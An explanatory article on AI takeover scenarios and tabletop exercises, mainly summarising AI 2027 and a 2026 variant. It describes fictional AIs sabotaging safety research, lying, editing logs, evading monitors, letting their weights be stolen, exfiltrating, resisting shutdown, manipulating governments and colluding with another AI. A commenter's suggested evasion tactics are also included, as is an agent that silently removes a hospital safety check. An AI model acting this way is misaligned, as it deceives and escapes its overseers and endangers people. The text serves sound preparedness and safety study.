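# Scenario exercises in which AI takeover is detected, contained or only partly succeeds

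## What these exercises are and how a takeover attempt can fall short

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. This has never happened, so people who want to prepare for it have to imagine it. Some write scenarios, which are stories of how events could unfold, with dates. Others run tabletop exercises, in which people spend a few hours playing governments, companies or AIs and deciding how to respond to a crisis. Forecasters, think tanks and governments have produced many of both since 2024.

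Experts disagree about how an attempted takeover would end, and about whether one could start at all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, says that some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Many outcomes are possible between these extremes. People might discover the AI late and still shut it down, or it might survive in hiding, or gain control of some of the world's infrastructure but never the rest.

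### The basic terms

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location instead of collecting the coin, but the two goals produced identical behaviour during training. Misalignment is hard to notice because a developer can see a system do everything correctly in training and still misjudge what it will do elsewhere.

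A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. An AI can therefore "escape" by being copied elsewhere while the original stays where it was, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model had the opportunity to copy what the researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers, and it did.

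Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI. A copy of an AI's weights on a stolen hard disk does nothing until a person or program loads it onto suitable hardware. An AI may therefore have its weights but lack the compute to use them, for example because it cannot pass the identity check for a cloud-computing account.

Loss of control is the broadest of these terms. Bengio and colleagues apply it when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A company has lost control of an AI agent if the agent is running on servers that nobody can locate, but not if the agent wipes a customer database and an engineer then switches it off. A rogue AI is one that no person or organisation controls. In rogue replication, rogue AIs acquire money and compute and use them to run more copies of themselves.

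Other definitions draw the line elsewhere. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared a range of them for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They found that some imply there is no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, splits the definition in two because the difference affects planning. People need a response plan if regaining control is extremely costly, but if it is impossible, such a plan is useless and only work done beforehand is worthwhile.

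People can also lose control without any AI trying to take it, for instance by handing over so many decisions that they can no longer manage without AI. Takeover exercises mostly concern cases in which an AI works against the people trying to control it.

### Stories and games

Scenario writing as a planning method goes back to the 1960s and Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces its popularity in business to the oil company Shell, which came through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors after using scenarios to plan. A scenario must be plausible, but it doesn't have to be likely.

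Scenarios appeal to forecasters because writing a story forces them to be specific. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario AI 2027, describes the process as repeatedly asking "what happens next?" Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's own drafting. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had built an AI that could outperform human programmers. Then they noticed that neither country would have a good way to check that the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist yet. They added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story. Someone arguing for a treaty in general terms could easily have missed this gap.

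But a scenario follows one path, chosen by its writers, so if the AI gives itself away, it is because they decided it would. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the risk of "illusory confidence", in which writers grow surer of a story as they fill it in, even of the parts they glossed over. Readers have a similar problem, since people tend to rate an event as more probable when they can picture it easily.

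*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) quotes a standard definition of a game by the wargaming expert Peter Perla. Its central condition is that events affect the players' decisions and those decisions affect events in return. A tabletop exercise is a fairly light form of game. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, says in *Exercise Descriptions* that it is meant to generate discussion of a hypothetical emergency. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place it between the decision game, in which people answer questions about a written prompt for an hour or two, and the full-scale wargame, which can take more than a week to play and a year to plan.

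Usually, a facilitator describes the situation, the players discuss it and commit to actions, and the facilitator rules on what those actions achieve. The next round starts from there. The facilitator may rule by their own judgement, but some games use a matrix to weigh an action against the resources behind it, and others appoint a separate panel of referees.

The AI Futures Project has produced both a written scenario, AI 2027, and a tabletop exercise (TTX) based on it. The exercise takes four hours, seats 8 to 14 people and begins in April 2027 of the story. From there, the written scenario runs to fixed endings, while the exercise has no set ending, and the AI Futures Project reports that "Every TTX is different." Players also add resistance that a lone author might forget to include. Someone playing the Chinese government, for example, will look for ways out of a treaty that an author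 might have let stand because the plot needed it.

When a facilitator decides whether the AI is misaligned, or whether a cyberattack works, even an open-ended game is partly scripted. In the format that RAND uses for its Robot Insurgency and other crisis exercises, the organisers prepare both rounds in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten to sixteen participants sit as a fictional National Security Council committee, receive a briefing, and debate what to recommend to the President. A second briefing then advances the crisis, usually for the worse. Notetakers record the debate throughout. The participants choose how to respond, but mostly to events the organisers have chosen. It is harder still to establish what an open-ended game shows about the real world.

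### Why use them for something that has never happened

Planners have no past AI takeovers to study, so they use games, as governments have done for earlier threats without precedent. RAND's *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?* (2020) cites Dark Winter, a 2001 bioterrorism game that exposed a shortage of vaccines and the difficulty of coordinating different levels of government. The commentary also warns that wargames do not predict the future or deliver validated solutions.

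Smith and colleagues think the US government is unlikely to deal with highly capable AI mainly through rules set in advance, because the effects are so uncertain. They expect policy to develop through crises that demand a response. If so, it helps to find out early what officials would want to know on the first day of a crisis and which tools they would need but not have. Rich Girven, also of RAND, says the exercises are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict what will happen.

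The practice has spread quickly. Girven counted 52 runs of nine AI crisis scenarios in about a year. A later report in the same series, RAND's *Infinite Potential* volume on loss of control, draws on 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played Cabinet members, though these involved criminals misusing a model rather than an AI pursuing its own goals. According to Axios reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the AI companies working through what they would do if a rogue AI disrupted finance, telecommunications or power.

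### Five outcomes

An attempted takeover can end in at least five ways, which one invented example can illustrate. A software company trains a model to manage its servers and rewards it for keeping services running. The model learns a slightly different goal from the one the company intended, which is to prevent any interruption, including its own replacement. The story could then go as follows, from least to most severe.

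1. People catch the AI before it acts. An engineer reading through the model's working notes finds a plan to copy its weights to an outside server. No copy has left the building. The company shuts the model down and goes back to an older one.

2. The AI acts and people stop it. The model gets its weights onto two rented servers and runs there for nine days, until the hosting firm spots a forged identity document and cuts both machines off. Investigators satisfy themselves that there were no other copies.

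3. The AI survives outside control, but people hold it in check. Copies reach several thousand hacked computers in a dozen countries before anyone notices. Cloud companies lock them out of the big data centres, which leaves them slow and short of money. Nobody can find the last of them.

4. The AI keeps a share. The copies gain control of a regional power grid and of a cluster of data centres that draws on it. After a blackout kills several hundred people, the government agrees to leave the cluster alone in exchange for the grid. It might also sign nothing and simply decide that retaking the cluster is too dangerous. Either way this is a partial takeover: AIs have lasting control of some resources, infrastructure or territory, and humans have the rest.

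5. The AI takes everything. Copies run the factories, communications and weapons of every major state. People may still be alive, perhaps even comfortable, but nothing they decide can change what the AIs do next.

The order reflects how much the AI holds at the end, not how much harm it does on the way. An attack that people eventually defeat could kill far more of them than the bargain over the power grid did. Stix and colleagues placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence, and drew three categories from the result: Deviation, for events that do limited harm and are fairly easy to contain; Bounded Loss of Control, for great damage that people can contain with difficulty; and Strict Loss of Control, for outcomes that are maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction. That scale suits an official who has to decide whether something counts as a national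 emergency. It is rather coarse for comparing failed takeovers, because a highly damaging shutdown, an AI that remains at large and perhaps even a negotiated share of control could all fall in the middle category.

The boundaries between these outcomes are also less firm than a numbered list implies. Investigators may not be able to establish whether an AI has been stopped or is only in check, since, as Gruetzemacher points out, a hostile system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices. A fugitive AI and one with a share both occupy hardware, but they differ in whether people could take it back without unacceptable losses. Any outcome short of the last may also be temporary, because an AI that holds three data centres when the story ends may hold thirty a year later, or none.

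### Four questions to put to every case

Detection means that people learn an AI is misaligned or already acting outside control. The first sign may come from inside the developer, such as a suspicious log or a failed test, or from outside, as damage. Inside signs tend to come earlier but are easier to explain away. Good test results offer limited reassurance, because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues note. Damage is harder to ignore, but it may not reveal who caused it. Working that out is called attribution, and it is separate from detection. A failing water system, for example, shows that something is wrong but not whether a state, a criminal gang or an AI is responsible.

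The authority to act against a takeover attempt and the means to do so often belong to different parties. A developer can switch off its own servers within minutes but has no power over a copy of the AI in another country. A government may have the legal right to order a shutdown but not know which machines to shut down. Even someone with both the authority and the means may hesitate if acting means giving up a commercial or military lead on evidence that is still in dispute.

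Once people have discovered the AI, it might do nothing because it has no way out, or it might hide, make copies of itself, offer a deal, threaten or attack. In a scenario the author decides this, and in a game a player or the facilitator does. Much of the ending depends on that choice and on what the AI had arranged before it was discovered. Two stories can look the same up to the day of discovery and then diverge completely because in one of them a second copy was already running somewhere else.

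Takeover attempts also differ in what the AI keeps at the end, and Gruetzemacher's distinction between containment and neutralisation helps describe this. Containment stops an AI from operating freely or spreading, even if some copies remain. Neutralisation removes the threat, so that people can safely lift the containment. If they lift it too soon, the AI can operate and spread again. Containment can also do serious harm to the people carrying it out, because hospitals and food supplies depend on the same networks and power stations as the AI. If people shut down the grid, an AI that survives only has to last until they need to restore power.

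## The AI 2027 ending in which a misaligned AI is caught and shut down

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of about 50 pages in which an American company builds an AI that secretly works against it. In one of the two endings, the AI's successors take over the world. In the other, people discover that the AI is misaligned and shut it down. This second ending follows a failed takeover attempt almost week by week, from the first odd test result to the shutdown, and then covers the years afterwards. It also includes a misaligned Chinese AI that nobody shuts down.

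### The authors, their method and their dates

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee whose shorter 2021 scenario correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, among other things. He worked with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. AI 2027 reached more people than most forecasts do, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

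The AI Futures Project wrote a draft of *AI 2027* forward from the present to an ending, then discarded it and started again. The online edition credits about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the group's best guess at the most likely continuation.

AI 2027 has two endings. The one written first, in which the AI wins, is a forecast. For the second, the team returned to the point where the story branches and looked for the events most likely to leave humans in control. They found this harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. The second ending is closer to a conditional forecast of how humans would probably stay in control from that point if they succeeded, and it can be a good one even if success is very unlikely.

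In the story, AI matches the best human AI researchers in August 2027 and far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task by December. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for a superhuman AI programmer by a year and a half.

The AI Futures Project revises these dates from time to time. At the start of 2026, it wrote in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of the scenario, that 2027 was still a top possibility but not its median forecast. It also expected much of that story to unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because the events depend more on how quickly AI improves once it is doing the research than on the year it starts.

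### The evidence against Agent-4

OpenBrain is a fictional stand-in for whichever American company leads the field. It uses its AIs mainly to speed up AI research, so each model helps build the next. Its main foreign competitor is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. Chinese spies steal the weights of an OpenBrain model called Agent-2 early in 2027, and by autumn DeepCent is only two months behind.

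In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its AI model Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. Agent-4 does much of its reasoning in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that it passes back to itself in place of written notes. People can't read neuralese. The previous model, Agent-3, is supposed to supervise Agent-4 but can't follow its neuralese either.

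Agent-4 is misaligned because of what its training rewarded, which was mostly success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training was meant to instil honesty, but outside a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, it scored convincing false claims as highly as true ones. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing AI research and gaining knowledge and influence. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as he must.

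Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model, Agent-5, if it keeps looking trustworthy. It plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that an escape would probably hurt the AI more than help it, since people would eventually notice. Agent-4 also deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

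That sabotage produces the first clue. Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, which should make them worse at their work. On some safety tasks the noisy copies do better, as if the noise had disrupted an effort by Agent-4 to spoil its own results. Agent-4 had foreseen a test like this and also underperformed on some unrelated tasks so that a comparison would show no difference, but it guessed wrong about which tasks would be used for the comparison.

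The second clue comes from probes, small detectors trained to recognise patterns of activity inside the model. They keep flagging thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while Agent-4 is doing unrelated work.

Neither clue is proof, because probes give false alarms and AI models often respond to small changes in ways nobody can explain. OpenBrain's safety team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that its methods would not reliably detect or remove scheming. Agent-4 could therefore pass the company's tests whether or not it is scheming. The team writes a memo asking to go back to Agent-3 until it knows more. Company leaders are interested but worry about handing the lead to China.

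In the AI Futures Project's short summary of the story, researchers catch their AI lying about research that could have exposed it. In the full version, they establish this only after the decision to slow down, so the people making that decision have much weaker evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that a real company would not catch such an AI at all.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to manage OpenBrain. The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project now depends on an AI that may be working against it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. As a compromise,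 the chief executive suggests continuing to use Agent-4 with some extra safety training and closer monitoring.

The story splits here into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gradually wins the trust of the American government and military. It then agrees with China's misaligned AI to create a joint successor, which in 2030 wipes out humanity with biological weapons and drones because people are in the way of its factories.

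### From the vote to the shutdown

In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, reversing its 6–4 vote in the race ending. Two members voting differently would be enough to account for the change. The faction that wants to keep racing is still strong, and OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down yet. It locks the shared memory bank that Agent-4's half a million copies had used to exchange thoughts directly, so they now have to send each other English messages on Slack.

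Agent-4 has told a lot of lies. Its copies no longer have a shared memory to keep their stories consistent, so many of them have to invent new lies to protect the old ones. Weaker AIs, which are fast enough to read everything on Slack, search the messages for these lies, and the safety team uses what they find to train a lie detector. AI companies already had such detectors but ignored them because they gave so many false alarms.

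OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers. Before this, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, only about ten people with access to its most secret work had spent at least a year on aligning superhuman AI. The newcomers increase that expertise fivefold, and the authors also expect them to reduce groupthink.

The enlarged team then questions Agent-4 about its past research on interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers mean. The team takes saved versions of the model from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolates them from each other, and asks each the same questions. Even without communicating, all the versions give the same simple excuse, that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. But the questioners are interpretability experts and ask for details. The versions have no single obvious lie to tell about these, so they contradict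 one another.

The team runs the new lie detector over Agent-4's earlier statements and works out that it had mostly solved interpretability. It had hidden the solution in order to use it to make the next AI loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3.

I think the order of events is the most instructive part, because the committee never had to decide whether to shut the AI down based on the original clues.

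Those clues justified only a modest step that OpenBrain could easily reverse. That step made Agent-4 easier to investigate, and the investigation produced evidence strong enough for a shutdown. A real company with ambiguous evidence could copy this approach, but it depends on the AI still being on the company's own servers, where people can cut its communications and question old versions of it. It also depends on Agent-4 having no detailed cover story ready, which is a little surprising because Agent-4 had prepared for the noise test.

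### Safer models and pooled compute

OpenBrain's replacement model, Safer-1, has to reason in English instead of neuralese. The developers avoid rewarding it for thoughts that look good, since that could teach it to write innocent thoughts while planning something else. They also paraphrase its reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to hide messages in the exact wording. On large tasks, they have separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

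This makes Safer-1 much weaker than Agent-4, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20 rather than 70. Safer-1 is still misaligned because most of its training is the same. But people can read its reasoning and would quickly notice any serious plotting, so it is contained. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention in a note that OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1 because humans can no longer keep up. That is hard to reconcile with having just shut Agent-4 down, and it lets an AI that wanted to corrupt its successor help build one.

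With the weaker model, OpenBrain loses its lead. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national security, to close the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American AI companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. DeepCent's models catch up by December, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute and slowly pulls ahead again.

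Pooling the compute also gives enormous power to the Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and about as many officials, including the President. Some members fantasise about making the AIs secretly loyal to themselves. The AIs' readable reasoning would also reveal a hidden loyalty, and every member can inspect the logs of what the others ask the AIs to do. The authors don't recommend this arrangement. By July 2026, Axios reported, they were instead calling for power to be spread across more companies and countries and for superintelligence to be delayed to 2040.

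Four Safer models follow one another in about six months:

| Model | Date in the story | Speed-up of AI research | Aligned? | Who can follow its reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20x | No | Humans |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Similar to Agent-4 in October 2027 | Yes | Humans |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200x | Apparently | Safer-2, but not humans |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not stated | Apparently | Not humans |

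To get from Safer-1 to Safer-2, researchers train many versions in different ways, read their reasoning to see which goals they have learned, and adjust the training. After that, each model helps people oversee a more capable one whose reasoning people can't follow unaided. Safer-4 is vastly smarter than any human. AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety, and if it is misaligned, the researchers won't be able to tell until it is too late. Some ask for more time, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind. OpenBrain has much better reason to trust Safer-4 than it had to trust Agent-4, but it would be no more likely to recover if it were wrong.

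### DeepCent-2 gets a share of space

China's leaders know what happened with Agent-4 and suspect that their own AI has the same problem. They can't slow down without falling further behind, so they choose a quick alignment method that seems sound to everyone in the room but fails.

By June 2028 Safer-4 strongly suspects that China's new model, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats offer to prove it if China will hand over the model's weights, but China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that the Chinese can run on their own computers, and DeepCent-2 passes them. The Americans point out that DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres and could have sabotaged the tests, but the Chinese don't act on the warning and leave DeepCent-2 in control of the evidence about itself. OpenBrain had also put its AI, Agent-4, in charge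 of security, but it then cut off Agent-4's communications and brought in people from outside.

In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits to being completely misaligned, in terms it could deny if Beijing found out. It wants power, compute and interesting research tasks forever, cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. The two agree to divide the resources of space. Safer-4 and its American partners get most of them because they are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let the United States replace the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more. They reach a deal easily because DeepCent-2 doesn't much value Earth, where all the humans live, and no human is using the rest of the solar system yet.

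Neither AI trusts the other, so to enforce the agreement they design a new AI, Consensus-1, and chips that can run nothing else. Consensus-1's first priority is to uphold the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their old chips at the same pace, while international monitors check. They don't have to find every chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to overcome the AI running on its own computers.

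Publicly, the deal is a peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House the whole truth, while DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only the public version. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, AI systems sabotage the government's attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup follows. The Communist Party then realises that DeepCent-2 has betrayed it.

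This ending is therefore a partial takeover. People stop Agent-4 while it is still inside the company that built it, but DeepCent-2 gains a permanent share of space. The deal still allows a good future for humans because one of the two AIs that negotiated it was working for them. In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the two countries adopt an AI with the same name through a similar treaty, but both of the AIs that design it are misaligned, and it kills everyone.

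The Oversight Committee controls the AIs, and AI 2027 considers it plausible either that the committee will give this power up to democratic institutions or that it will keep it for good.

### What has to go right

The slowdown ending depends on at least five things.

1. People get evidence they can use. Agent-4 is good at hiding but makes mistakes, and its secret research turns out to be simple enough for human experts to understand. The authors also think that misalignment would be much easier to notice if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned in honest English, so real developers might have an easier time than OpenBrain.

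2. A divided committee votes the right way. The committee exists because of public anger and White House nerves, and both owe a good deal to the whistleblower. If nobody had leaked the memo, the decision might have stayed with executives who were reluctant to slow down.

3. OpenBrain has a lead to spend. It can afford to spend October training a weaker model because it starts two months ahead, and it can recover because the government then gives it other companies' compute.

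4. There are older models to fall back on. Agent-3 is misaligned as well, but it isn't plotting against anyone, and OpenBrain can build Safer-1 on the basic training of Agent-2. If the scheming had begun a generation or two earlier, restarting the older models would have put a different schemer to work.

5. Agent-4 doesn't resist. It notices that people are watching it more closely and mostly sticks to its assigned tasks until they turn it off.

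Kokotajlo has since backed away from part of the third assumption. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a long response to the scenario, criticised the story for having one clear front-runner with its rivals months behind. Replying on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo conceded that the race had turned out closer than he had realised. He still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess, since one company could easily pull a couple of months ahead again within a few years. But in a close race, a company that stops to retrain its AI may lose its place to an American competitor whose AI is no safer. The government would then have to step in before the slowdown rather than a month after it.

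The same response, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, complains more broadly that the slowdown ending depends on luck. It was written by Max Harms and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Harms works, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path the scenario offers and says the slowdown is full of "wildly optimistic miracles". Harms doesn't object to writing a hopeful story, as long as readers know that it is one.

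AI 2027 concedes much of this. It says the ending makes optimistic assumptions about how easy alignment will be, describes it as muddling through partly thanks to luck, and doesn't recommend it as a plan. It also says that many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it, and invites them to write their own version in about ten pages. If that is right, Harms's complaint applies to the companies' real plans as well as to the story.

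If each of the five conditions had a 60% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 8% of the time. They are not really independent, though. Stronger evidence would make the vote less close, and a bigger lead would make the committee more willing to slow down. There are also other ways to stop an AI, so one failed condition would rule out this particular story but not necessarily a good ending.

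### Why doesn't Agent-4 fight back?

The fifth assumption has drawn the most specific criticism. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, one reader asks why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain lock the memory bank. The reader argues that Agent-4 should anticipate the decision, since it runs the company's cybersecurity, knows the techniques for detecting misalignment, and could read the messages in which people discuss their findings.

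One of the scenario's authors calls this a good objection and gives several answers. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but only mediocre at office politics. If it is persuasive enough to sway the committee, the story becomes the race ending. The committee might also decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before it can react. Trying to escape while people were still collecting evidence would have been very risky.

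The reader replies that doing nothing is risky too, and suggests three things Agent-4 could have done at fairly low risk. It could have planted a backdoor in the network that would work even after a shutdown. It could have let a competitor steal its weights and blamed the theft on the difficulty of cyber defence. Or it could have influenced the vote by leaking embarrassing facts about its opponents and giving better advice to its allies. The reader also doubts that OpenBrain could plan, write and test a way to lock the memory without the AI that guards its network finding out.

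The author accepts that these strategies are plausible, though the first two look riskier than the third. None of them came up in the group's own games, but that might only mean that the players lacked imagination. The author calls the objection the best the group has received so far.

The scenario offers a possible explanation for why the copies of Agent-4 put up so little resistance after the vote. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time in ordinary research. Only the collective tries to preserve itself, and locking the shared memory breaks it up. But this doesn't explain why Agent-4 stayed put in the weeks before the vote, when the collective was intact and the safety team's memo was already circulating. Agent-4 had stayed put because OpenBrain trusted it and would let it build Agent-5, but that reason was much weaker once the memo was on the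 front page of the New York Times.

The AI Futures Project later took up the objection in its 2026 variant of the scenario, in which Agent-4 anticipates the shutdown and exfiltrates a copy of itself first.

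## A 2026 variant in which the AI escapes shutdown and strikes a deal

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* keeps most of the characters and dates of AI 2027 but changes two things. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4, which did not resist shutdown in the earlier story, has prepared for attempts to shut it down. The main author, who signs only as Steven, wrote the scenario during MATS, an AI safety research training programme. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events and agree that they are at least plausible, a weaker claim than Kokotajlo made for AI 2027.

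The smaller changes are that alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and the AIs rely more on persuasion and manipulation. The easier alignment probably matters most, because one of the AIs is therefore on the humans' side when the bargaining starts.

### Four deaths in a hospital

OpenBrain, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs all need money to keep up with each other, so in May and June 2027 they start selling agents that can do much of the world's remote work. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses its medication. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the program run faster. The check was rarely needed, but when the system comes under heavy load some weeks later, it dispenses extra doses and four intensive-care patients die.

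NeuroMorph reviews the model's records and finds that it had identified the risk of an overdose but had not reported it. Neuro-2 wasn't plotting anything, but its training had rewarded speed and never included the conditions that made speed dangerous in the hospital. The deaths are therefore evidence of a model cutting corners, not of one trying to take over.

They still change what the government is willing to do. People are already angry about unemployment, and protests break out in several states. Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their leading models for testing and sets aside $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises safety's share of its compute from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%.

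Elaris gains the most from NeuroMorph's new research. It had avoided models that reason in unreadable neuralese because it couldn't catch their bad behaviour. With NeuroMorph's methods, it trains a neuralese model, Elara-3, that behaves well. Elara-3 is in fact aligned, but people take months to become fairly confident of this.

### Two AIs examine each other

In September a group of OpenBrain researchers circulates a memo with evidence against Agent-4, which has been expecting something like this. Agent-4 could copy its weights to an outside server but keeps that as a last resort, because an escaped copy would have little compute, no allies and no excuse if someone caught it.

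Agent-4 instead decides to let itself be stolen. Chinese hackers often try to steal model weights from American companies, and Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it only has to let the next attempt succeed and hide the traces. The LessWrong reader had suggested almost the same tactic. In this version, the hackers don't realise they had help, and OpenBrain doesn't notice the theft.

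A whistleblower leaks the memo on 10 October. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, as it does in AI 2027, but by then a complete copy is in China. The leak also pushes Elaris and NeuroMorph into a merger they had been discussing. The White House wants better evidence, and the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to assess each other's alignment.

The Department of Energy starts fresh copies of both models, isolates them from their other copies so that they can't collude, and gives them each other's memories and logs. In a week the models run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. They decode each other's neuralese and set each other tasks while watching for sabotage. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 edited its own logs before the tests began, and it keeps pointing to the most suspicious-looking parts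 of Elara-3's records. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

They do conclude in their report that if either model is hostile, it could probably protect its goals against further training, so the developers would have to start again with a new model. That rules out extra safety training, the chief executive's compromise for Agent-4 in AI 2027. The President decides that an AI "more likely than not to be misaligned" cannot keep running and orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy. Elara-3 may continue under strict controls.

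This President acts on weaker evidence than OpenBrain had when it shut down Agent-4 in AI 2027. The decision is probably easier because the country has another leading AI to fall back on. The shutdown order works on every server it reaches.

### A stolen copy finds willing hosts

In China, DeepCent has its own misaligned AI, Deep-1, which already handles the company's security and decides which experiments to run. When staff ask it to study the stolen Agent-4 weights, it starts a few copies of Agent-4 and talks to them, evading the company's monitoring. The two AIs agree to work together and spread hundreds of thousands of copies of both models through DeepCent's systems, so that neither can seize power without the other. Agent-4's knowledge of AI research makes Deep-1 so much more capable that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

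China's experts then read the published American test results with help from Deep-1, which steers them towards doubt. Many conclude that Washington shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American dominance. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway, because its own model is now nearly as good. Before the freeze takes effect, Agent-4 sends its weights to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

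On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its weights on every platform it can reach. By the time American officials have removed them from the major sites, anyone with enough compute can run it. Agent-4 doesn't much care who does, because it is confident that nobody can change its goals, and it can refuse or do poor work if a user asks for something that would set it back.

The AI most wants governments to host it. It contacts leaders in several dozen countries and tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American power. It admits that they have reason not to trust it, but argues that they have more reason to distrust a country that could have superintelligence within a year. It promises that they can watch everything it does and shut it down whenever they like. It also tells leaders who might be tempted that its abilities are useful for personal and political gain.

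This pitch works on countries that have no comparable AI. America and China could switch Agent-4 off and still have a leading model, but Brazil or Pakistan would be giving up the only one they could control. Hosting also makes the AI harder to remove. If it were hiding on hacked machines, it would have to find its own compute, and the owners could wipe it when they noticed. A host country gives it a national data centre and has officials who want to keep it, and an outside government that tried to destroy it would be attacking another state.

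### The American offer and its limits

Washington tries to deter countries from hosting Agent-4 and to remove their need for it. It threatens any host with broad trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also sets aside 15% of America's AI compute for a "Sovereign Compute Fund", which gives countries access to a version of Elara-3 far more capable than the public one. In return, they must let American auditors search their large data centres for Agent-4's "fingerprint", a signature that identifies the model when it runs. The United States also opens its own data centres to foreign inspectors and offers its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees American AI.

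The allies and some other countries accept. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously begin using Agent-4 for minor tasks.

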